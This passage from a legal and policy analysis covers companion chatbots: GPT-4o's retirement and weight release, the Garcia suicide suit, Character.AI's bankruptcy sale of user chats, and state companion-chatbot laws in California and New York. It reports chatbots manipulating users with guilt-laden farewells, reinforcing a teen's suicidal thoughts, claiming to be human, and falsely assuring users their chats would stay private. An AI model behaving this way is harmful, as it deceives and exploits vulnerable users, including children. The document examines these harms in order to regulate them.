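An operator could let users export their chat history, saved memories and the persona's description in a format that other services can read. This would cost the company little and would help people who, like some of the Soulmate users, think of the persona as portable. It would not console those who think the companion was the model. The main danger is that a companion that encouraged someone's delusions could resume doing so on a less careful service. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed liked Grok because it had fewer guardrails. Exported files can also leak. But users can already copy their conversations by hand, so an export button adds convenience more than danger.

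**Continued access.** Replika's February 1 cutoff and OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 both let existing users keep the version they were used to. Closing the old version to new users limits how many people it can harm, but it leaves the most attached users, who may include the most dependent ones, with the version the company considers riskier. A company facing lawsuits over a model has a further reason to refuse continued access, since selling it could look like indifference to the danger. A reasonable compromise would be to offer age-verified adults access for a fixed period, with a separate system watching for signs of crisis. Minors should get notice and help with the transition, but there is little justification for keeping them on a model that its maker is withdrawing for their safety.

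**Release of the weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version under a license that permits commercial use. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's 2024 safety assessment had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. But the assessment rated it medium-risk for persuasion, the risk that matters most with a companion. The assessment also predates the March 2025 version.

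Publishing GPT-4o's weights would give users a companion that no company could take away, but it could not be undone. Anyone could remove the safeguards or make the model more relationship-seeking, as the researchers in the month-long British trial did with Llama. A companion app for teenagers could adopt the model immediately. Many attached users would still depend on some operator, because GPT-4o is probably too large to run on a home computer, and a small hosting business might be less careful than OpenAI. An earlier petition with 472 signatures proposed a research-only license, which would reduce commercial misuse but could not prevent copying.

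The coalition's fallback request, a public promise not to delete the model, is much safer. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies rarely delete retired models anyway. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI had not answered the campaigners by October. Stored weights add almost no risk as long as they stay secure, and they would let OpenAI bring GPT-4o back for existing users if a court or legislature required it.

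## Character.AI in court, in bankruptcy and at auction

Luka and OpenAI stayed in business after changing their companions, but Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' private conversations up for sale. Families had sued the company, and 46 states and territories had investigated it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI personas. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew the boy into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

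American courts rarely hold anyone liable for the effect of words or ideas, so Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI was a defective product. They alleged that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to block indecent content and let its characters pass for real people. They also claimed the company knew of the danger and failed to warn families. Florida courts mainly ask whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, while many other states ask whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost.

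The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, just as courts had protected a rock song and a role-playing game in earlier suits over suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that Character.AI counts as a product when a claim concerns a defect in the app, but not when it concerns ideas or expression within the app. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

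Her ruling on speech was narrower than many headlines suggested. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, which left the question open. The company might well have won this argument eventually, since a reader's right to receive a text does not obviously depend on a human having written it. But that would not have ended the case, because a missing age check is not speech.

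Conway's distinction between the app and its expression is hard to apply to a companion. A notification sent to bring back an absent user is clearly a feature of the app. "You're leaving already?" is a line of dialogue, which an operator would call expression. The user's lawyers would answer that the operator made a design decision when it trained its model to keep people talking, but they would need the company's internal records to prove that it trained the model that way.

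Garcia would also have had to prove that the design caused her son's death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions. Conway allowed the claim because the company had arguably created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, but a jury could have disagreed.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for an undisclosed amount. The court dismissed her suit that October without a jury trial. At least seven families have sued, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, so other judges may follow it or ignore it.

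### The ban for minors and the Kentucky suit

Before it settled, the company had already removed the feature at the center of the lawsuits, open-ended conversations with its personas, for users under 18. It announced the change in October 2025 with just under four weeks' notice and set a daily time limit in the meantime. The company described the change as "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

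Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general thought the ban inadequate because it applies only to minors whom the company correctly identifies, teenagers can get around it, and it does not cover a feature called Stories. It is also voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders. By October, no other state had done so. The complaint alleges, according to Jones, that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that use. Unlike Garcia, Kentucky does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, because it is enforcing its consumer protection and privacy laws.

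The figures that later dominated the bankruptcy also came from the Kentucky complaint. By March 13, 2025, the company's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose users had given an age under 18. The true number of minors is almost certainly higher, because a child could open an adult account by entering a false birth date.

### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

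Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The chief executive, Colin Adams, attributed the filing under oath to high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and potential investors' fear of litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

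The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but the business was also failing because it could not cover its costs. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about 70 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users, even though the average user spent two hours a day on the app.

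The table lists the main steps in the case, *In re Character Technologies, Inc.*, No. 26-11603, before Judge Brendan Shannon. A "stalking horse" is an opening bidder whose offer sets the minimum price at an auction.

| Date (2026) | Event | Docket document |
|---|---|---|
| October 13 | Company asks to sell its assets, with Disney as stalking horse for some of them | 15 |
| October 14 | 40 attorneys general file a notice of interest | 33 |
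| November 14 | Company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as stalking horse for the rest, at $10 million plus some liabilities | 164 |
| November 18 | US Trustee appoints Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman | 182 |
| November 20 | 42 attorneys general object to the Smirks and Pangs sale | 219 |
| December 1 | Auction | |
| December 7–8 | Scheduled hearing on whether to approve the sales | |

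### What the attorneys general objected to

The proposed sale included account details and chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, as well as IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Some chats were sexually explicit, and in others users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm or eating disorders, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The opening bid, which also covered the app and its models, was less than 50 cents per account.

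The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could pass the data on without telling anyone. They were also suspicious of the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. The contract named no investors and required the bidder to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

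Removing users' names would not solve the privacy problem. The states pointed out in their October notice that months of conversation can reveal a person's job, home life and location, which is enough to identify many people. Character.AI users had also told their companions about partners, parents and friends, who never agreed to any privacy policy.

### How bankruptcy law treats a promise not to sell

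Congress wrote the present rule after the dot-com crash. Toysmart, an online toy store that had promised never to share customers' information, tried to sell its customer list when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued, and the two sides agreed that Toysmart could sell the list only along with the business, and only to a buyer in a related market who agreed to keep the old privacy promises and ask for customers' consent before changing them. The sale never happened, and a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid to have the list destroyed. The American Bankruptcy Institute traces the later legislation to this case and a similar one involving Living.com. The Toysmart conditions still serve as a template for such sales, according to *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019).

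Under the resulting statute, reproduced in Casemine's *11 U.S.C. § 363*, the limits on selling customers' data depend on the privacy policy in effect on the day the company files for bankruptcy. If that policy does not prohibit transfers to outsiders, the statute adds no special protection. If it does, the company may sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after an ombudsman's review. According to FindLaw, the ombudsman can advise the judge on the privacy consumers could lose or gain. To approve the sale, the judge must also find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws. Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) stresses that these rules do not ban such sales.

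Character.AI's policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," a sentence the attorneys general have quoted repeatedly. The same policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business, and the company argued that this permitted the sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. California's privacy act, for example, does not count it as a "sale" when a buyer takes over a business and its customer data in bankruptcy, provided the buyer keeps using the data lawfully. But most users have never read that definition and would reasonably take the sentence as a promise that nobody would buy their chats.

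The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on July 1, while it was already looking for a buyer. A weakness in the statute is that a company that expects to fail can amend its policy beforehand and be judged by the new version. Consumer law may fill this gap. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, the maker of Hooked on Phonics, for applying a loosened privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. If Character.AI's older policies were stricter, the states could use the same reasoning to show that the sale would break consumer law. The Trustee asked Character.AI for those earlier versions.

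When someone asked a Character.AI chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission." The Trustee quoted this reply in its filing. A lawyer might argue that the reply is a disclosed policy under the bankruptcy statute, but a judge is more likely to treat it as evidence that the company deceived its users. The reply may have mattered far more to an attached user than the written policy did.

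Shannon did not require an ombudsman at first, but on October 30 he encouraged the company to consider one. The states had obtained the appointment of one by mid-November, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Thomson then had less than three weeks before the sale hearing to examine data from 21 million accounts. Christopher Bradley notes in the Hastings Law Journal that the ombudsman rule covers only some bankruptcies, and that fear of liability restrains a company less once it is in financial distress.

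### The auction and the minors' data

Competition roughly tripled the price. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash. Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of the technology, but not the app or users' chats, for $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) also denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the app. Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, since the states had been fighting a sale that included them. But the exclusion does not cover every child's conversations, because children who gave a false age have accounts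 marked as adult. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023 is now an adult, and the announcement does not explain how the company will treat the messages that person wrote as a child.

Minors' conversations may also survive inside Character.AI's models, because the company trains them on users' interactions. Deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The states therefore asked Shannon to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. Jones supports this and cites two FTC orders as precedents. One required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy algorithms built with its users' biometric information, and the other required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with young children's data. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had recorded where each model's training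 data came from, so a court could probably identify the affected models.

If those models were destroyed, adult users would lose the personas they know, as GPT-4o's users did, and the company would have less to sell to pay its creditors, who may include injured families. Shannon could reasonably order destruction of models that depended heavily on unlawfully collected children's data, but the case is weaker for models in which such data played a small part.

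Adults attached to a companion have an interest in the sale that the privacy debate tends to overlook. If the chat histories do not transfer, the companion's memory does not transfer either. If nobody buys the app, the companion disappears, as Soulmate's did. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. An opt-in would suit both attached users and people who have left the app. Someone who still talks to a companion every evening could agree at the next login, and the company could delete the chats of people who never returned. There must be many such people, since more than nine million American accounts would be idle even if all 12 million monthly users were American and had one account each.

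Judges tend to approve such sales with conditions. In 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data in bankruptcy to a nonprofit led by its co-founder, which agreed to honor the existing privacy policy. Shannon had not ruled on the Character.AI sales by December 5, and the company hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

### Eight states against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI in the same month that Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. The states say that ChatGPT violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The claim about adults has to be narrower than the claim about children, because a state that objects to a product adults choose to use must generally show that the company misled them or treated them unfairly.

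The legal theory resembles Kentucky's, but OpenAI has the money to pay a large penalty and to fight the case for years. It will almost certainly still be running ChatGPT when a court decides, so an order to change the product would affect hundreds of millions of users. The states had tried and failed to agree on terms with Character Technologies before October, and then had to pursue the same aims by objecting to a sale. A case against a general-purpose assistant is harder in one respect, because OpenAI can point to the many people who use ChatGPT for work and never become attached to it.

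### What liability achieves when the company cannot pay

A bankruptcy filing stops most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims become unsecured creditors, who are paid only after lenders with collateral, the lawyers running the bankruptcy and certain other priority claims. The winning bids total about $45 million in cash, roughly five months of the company's losses, so little may be left for unsecured creditors. Insurance or a solvent co-defendant can make a large difference to people with injury claims. Google was a defendant in Garcia's suit, and Conway let claims against it proceed, so the families had a defendant that could pay even if Character Technologies could not.

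The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will probably not inherit claims for harm the personas did before the sale. Bankruptcy courts can sell assets "free and clear", and the federal appeals court that covers Delaware has applied this to claims that would otherwise follow a business to its new owner. Smirks and Pangs could therefore run the same personas and be liable only for harm they do after the sale. The rule helps creditors, because buyers would pay less for a business that came with its old lawsuits.

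Liability also gives a company with few assets too little reason to be careful. Suppose a company with $45 million in assets faces a one-in-ten risk of causing $500 million in harm, and a $10 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million in harm. But the company can lose no more than its $45 million, so its own expected loss is only $4.5 million, and it saves money by going without the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Requiring companion operators to carry liability insurance would reduce it, because an insurer that expected to pay would charge more to a company without an age check.

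The lawsuits had some effect. According to the states' notice, several of them began investigating because of the 2024 wrongful death suit. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while the families' cases were pending, and Adams's testimony suggests that investors had begun to count lawsuits as a cost of backing such a company. That pressure works before a company fails, when the people it reaches still have money to lose.

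Bankruptcy also restricts government enforcement less than private claims. A state may continue a case to protect the public and enforce an order to stop unlawful conduct, although it must wait with other creditors for any money. Kentucky can therefore keep pursuing the company, but if the company has sold its app, an order against it would do little unless it also bound the buyer. That makes the conditions the states want Shannon to attach to the sale more important. They include age checks that do not rely on a typed birth date, the removal of characters posing as therapists, and a chance for every user to delete their data before the transfer. If he leaves them out, users will depend on the new owner's goodwill and whatever duties the law imposes on any companion operator.

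## Companion chatbot laws in California, New York and other states

Whoever takes over Character.AI will have to follow state laws passed after Sewell Setzer died. In September 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson) counted twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter laws for minors, which will also affect adults who do not prove their age.

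### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, responds in a humanlike way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of how the company markets it, so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. It excludes bots used only for customer service, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that do not form relationships.

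Some duties protect users of every age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is artificial. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

SB 243 adds three duties when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to an AI. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, they may apply to very few minors on a service that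 never checks ages.

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum matters because few people could calculate their losses from a missing notice. If 10,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million.

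The California Legislature's analysis *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but no provision forbids manipulation. A companion chatbot may beg an adult or a child to stay in the conversation, as long as the operator gives the required notices.

### Adam's Law

In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep minors away from any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation, because he feared it would amount to a total ban. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then proposed a ballot measure, but halted it after other child safety groups objected. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning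 teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), says that businesses generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements, which gives companies a commercial reason to accept such rules.

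Under the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For a child, the companion's memory of past conversations and its notifications are off by default, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

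Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new companion. They must also arrange an independent audit by 2029 and then every two years, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, the products most likely to foster attachment.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its obligations start on July 1, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). For those six months, California will apparently require neither SB 243's three-hour reminder nor the new law's time limits.

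Adam's Law also makes suing harder for children in one respect. A child must prove actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum in damages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. From July 2027 operators may not sell children's personal information gathered through a companion, though a bankrupt operator might argue that transferring the whole business to a buyer does not count as selling the information.

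### New York's two laws

New York regulated companion chatbots before California did. Its 2025 law requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law protects both adults and minors, but Tobey and colleagues note that it has no extra protections for minors.

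The second law, S9051B, is far stricter. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Common Sense Media and the state attorney general backed it, and the Assembly passed it unanimously despite significant opposition from technology and business groups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve forbidden features. The examples in the table are invented.

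| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or feels human emotions | "I was lonely all day." |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your girlfriend, I get a say." |
| Present a reply as its personal opinion or an emotional appeal | "Please stay, for me." |
| Flatter the user | "Nobody is as clever as you." |
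| Bring up the user's emotions unprompted | "Are you feeling low again?" |
| Use health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | "How did your interview go?" |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "A real person is typing this." |
| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
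| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mother about us." |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Continuing a story instead of offering a helpline |
| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit content | Sexual role-play |

The list does not mention guilt, but a companion that makes a child feel guilty about leaving normally does so by claiming to have feelings or making an emotional appeal, and the law forbids both.

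The ban on using old personal details would change companions most. Daniel, the imaginary companion who asked a woman on Thursday about the interview she had mentioned on Monday, could not do the same for a 15-year-old in New York. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health. But the clause forbids features that use the information and does not require operators to delete it.

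S9051B applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language and adapts to the user, whether or not it simulates a relationship. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini plainly qualify. The law exempts customer service bots and research or technical assistants only if they cannot discuss other subjects.

An operator may offer the features forbidden for minors only to users it has verified are adults. It can accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are over 18, so anyone whose age it has not checked gets the version meant for minors. A 35-year-old New Yorker who refuses the check will have a companion that cannot express love or remember what they confided the day before. Replika users similarly lost some of their companions' features in 2023.

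Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation for harm, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text does not define whether a violation is one message, one child or one feature, which could greatly change the total. A court can also hold affiliated companies liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. That would help recover money from a rich parent company that uses a subsidiary with little money to avoid liability, but not from an independent company that has run out of money.

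### "I'll be sad if you go"

Suppose a companion sends this message to someone who has just said goodnight.

| User | California in 2026 | California from July 2027 | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, and the operator knows it | Allowed, with an AI notice and three-hour reminders | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Forbidden |
| 35, with age checked | Allowed, with an AI notice if users could be misled | Same as in 2026 | Allowed, with AI notices at the start and every three hours |
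| 15 or 35, with age unchecked | Allowed, with an AI notice if users could be misled | Same as for a known child | Forbidden |

The message falls under two of the prohibitions in Adam's Law because it claims an emotion and discourages a break. A single such message would not necessarily break the law, since the operator could show that it had trained and tested the companion to avoid sending them. New York's law has no similar allowance for reasonable efforts. In both states, though, an operator could lawfully send the message to a 15-year-old who had passed an approved age check as an adult.

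The laws are less clear about the message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people talking longest in the farewell experiments. It doesn't claim that the chatbot has feelings, and it appeals more to curiosity than to emotion. California's ban on discouraging breaks probably covers it. In New York, the operator could argue that no clause covers it, because the engagement clause applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail. A regulation from the attorney general against messages like this would settle the question.

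### Washington, Oregon, Colorado and Connecticut

Tobey and colleagues find that all twelve state laws require a crisis protocol and disclosure that the chatbot is AI. Ten also protect minors, typically from sexual content, manipulative ways of prolonging use, and emotional dependence. Four of the laws that start in 2027 differ from the rest in ways that matter to users who are attached to a chatbot.

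| State | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|
| Washington | Operators must prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, adult or minor |
| Oregon | If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the operator must intervene further, following clinical best practices |
| Colorado | Operators must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate every user's age |
| Connecticut | Operators may not offer minors a companion if it is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions |

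Washington's rule protects adults such as Thongbue Wongbandue, who was assured by a Meta chatbot that it was real. A small notice at the top of the screen does little for someone whose companion contradicts it. Oregon's rule addresses a problem especially likely to affect attached users, who may return to the same companion every night in the same state of mind and see the same helpline number each time.

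Connecticut has enacted much the same approach that Newsom vetoed in California. The weakness of this approach is that a determined user can get almost any language model to write something harmful, so a strict reading of the law would bar minors from every companion chatbot. Supporters of the law can answer that a harm is not reasonably foreseeable if the company has tested for it and fixed what it found. The courts will have to decide how much testing is enough.

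### Why adults get notices and referrals

The laws protect minors more than adults partly because of the cases that prompted them. Sponsors in California and New York have cited the deaths of teenagers, and Governor Hochul read aloud a letter from a Californian mother at the signing. Adults can also decide for themselves whether an affectionate companion is worth the money and time, and the small average effects found in trials give the state little ground to disagree.

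Under the US Constitution, courts let states restrict some material for children that adults have a right to see. Courts are also more willing to accept a rule requiring a company to state a fact than one forbidding it to send an adult an affectionate message.

These reasons justify different rules for adults, but they do not justify leaving adults with no protection from manipulation. A rule requiring operators to let adults end a conversation without pressure to stay would not stop anyone from having a companion. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked California to extend SB 1119's protections to all users, but the legislature did not. China, by contrast, has imposed duties toward adult users as well.

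### Whether "this is an AI" reduces attachment

Reminders that a companion is software can weaken attachment only if the attachment depends on people forgetting this, and most evidence suggests that it doesn't. A 2026 paper by Fraser and colleagues, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, reports that users often know a companion is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful. Minnesota's attorney general concluded that companions convey a misleading sense of humanness despite reminders in the product. In the month-long British trial, people also grew attached to a model while knowing it was software.

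This evidence is indirect. It shows that people can be attached to a chatbot they know is not human, but not whether they would have been more attached without reminders. It also doesn't cover the people most likely to be confused, such as young children or adults with cognitive problems. For them, a clear notice may prevent a dangerous mistake, even if it has no effect on anyone else's attachment.

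The timing of SB 243's reminder is also a problem. A teenager who spends about two hours a day on Character.AI, the platform's average, would never reach the three-hour reminder. Teenagers who chat all night would see it, but a line of text is probably too weak for them. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed found that reminders can also hurt.

Adam's Law replaces the three-hour reminder with periodic AI notices and daily limits. The limits should have more effect because they end the session whether or not the child agrees with the message. A child could still switch to another company's chatbot, since the two-hour limit applies to each operator separately.

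TechNet, a technology trade group, complained to California's legislators that they were adding rules without any record of how SB 243 was working. The annual reports the law requires will provide little evidence of this, because they count crisis referrals but don't cover reminders, time spent or attempts to quit. Operators could learn how well different reminders work by testing them on randomly assigned groups of adult users.

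### The free speech objection

The laws require companies to say some things and forbid their chatbots to say others, and both can conflict with the First Amendment. Required messages on social media have already been challenged in court. On November 13, 2026, the internet trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring warnings, according to the group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). A court had already blocked a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. An AI notice is easier to defend than a health warning because it states a plain fact about the product, and courts generally let states require factual disclosures in commerce. A reminder to take a break is closer to advice, so it is more open to challenge.

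Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech remains unsettled, and the judge in Garcia's case left the question open. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that a state may restrict an AI that operates on its own. They also cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which she suggested that protection may weaken as an AI's choices become more remote from any human's. The staff also quote Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who reply that people sometimes shape a model carefully to express their own views, so courts would have to examine each system.

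Users have speech rights as well. A 15-year-old who writes a vampire story with a chatbot is expressing something, even if the chatbot is not. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and challengers to the chatbot laws will rely on that decision.

States can point to more recent rulings. The Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornography sites in 2025, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticize the Ohio decision as a product of moral panic that ignored conflicting evidence about harm. The pornography ruling may help the states less than it seems to, because it concerned material that they could already keep from children, and there is no similar tradition of restricting what a chatbot can say to a child about being fond of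 them.

New York's ban on "personal opinions" is probably the provision most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it would cover a chatbot's view of a novel as well as its pleas to the user. Bans on sexual content for minors and on encouraging suicide should survive much more easily. Limits on memory, notifications and session length concern how the product works, so states can argue that they barely affect speech. The New York law and both California laws provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force.

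No lawsuit against a companion chatbot law itself appears to have made the news by early December 2026, but one case could affect New York's. NetChoice has sued to block the state's SAFE for Kids Act, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). The chatbot law takes its approved methods of checking age from that act. If the act's age rules were not in effect, operators would have to use the chatbot law's fallback standard, so a victory for NetChoice would not automatically free them from checking ages.

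### What an age check costs in privacy

Companion users have unusual reasons to dislike age checks. An adult who willingly shows identification in a liquor store may not want a face scan or driver's license linked to several years of romantic messages. The Character.AI auction has shown what can happen to such messages when a company fails.

California tries to let companion apps check age without identity documents by having the device supply the user's age bracket. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system will ask for the user's age and send apps the matching bracket, which is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. According to Eichen and Leong, a chatbot reached through a web browser may not get this signal. Its operator would then have to meet the standard in a separate social media law, whose draft rules allow facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic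 methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor.

New York requires operators to offer more than one method for the check, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information collected immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for any other purpose.

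These safeguards address much of the objection if operators follow them, but age checks can still be wrong. A child who borrows a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult. Facial estimates are least useful for people near 18, so a careful operator will ask many young adults for stronger proof. Cryptographic methods seem the best choice for companion users, since the operator learns only that the person is old enough. The alternative, a typed birth date, let children into Replika and Character.AI.

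### Which chatbots and replies the laws cover

While California's SB 243 was awaiting signature, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that a hotel's virtual concierge might become a companion chatbot if guests enjoyed talking to it. The bill's exemption for bots used only for customer service should protect most concierges, and one that forgets each guest cannot sustain a relationship, as the definition requires. New York's exemption is narrower. A concierge that will write a poem on request would not qualify because it can respond outside its purpose, so the hotel would have to restrict it or check guests' ages.

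General assistants are harder to regulate. TechNet argues that time limits designed for companions make little sense for a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork, but the same teenager may confide in that assistant an hour later. California could address this by exempting sessions inside a school's own service and keeping the limits for private use. Its law already lets parents change the limits.

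Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a girl asks a chatbot which of two essay openings is better, "The second one is stronger" might count as a personal opinion, and "Good start" might count as flattery. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over either reply, but a company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation may train its chatbot to be curt with anyone under 18.

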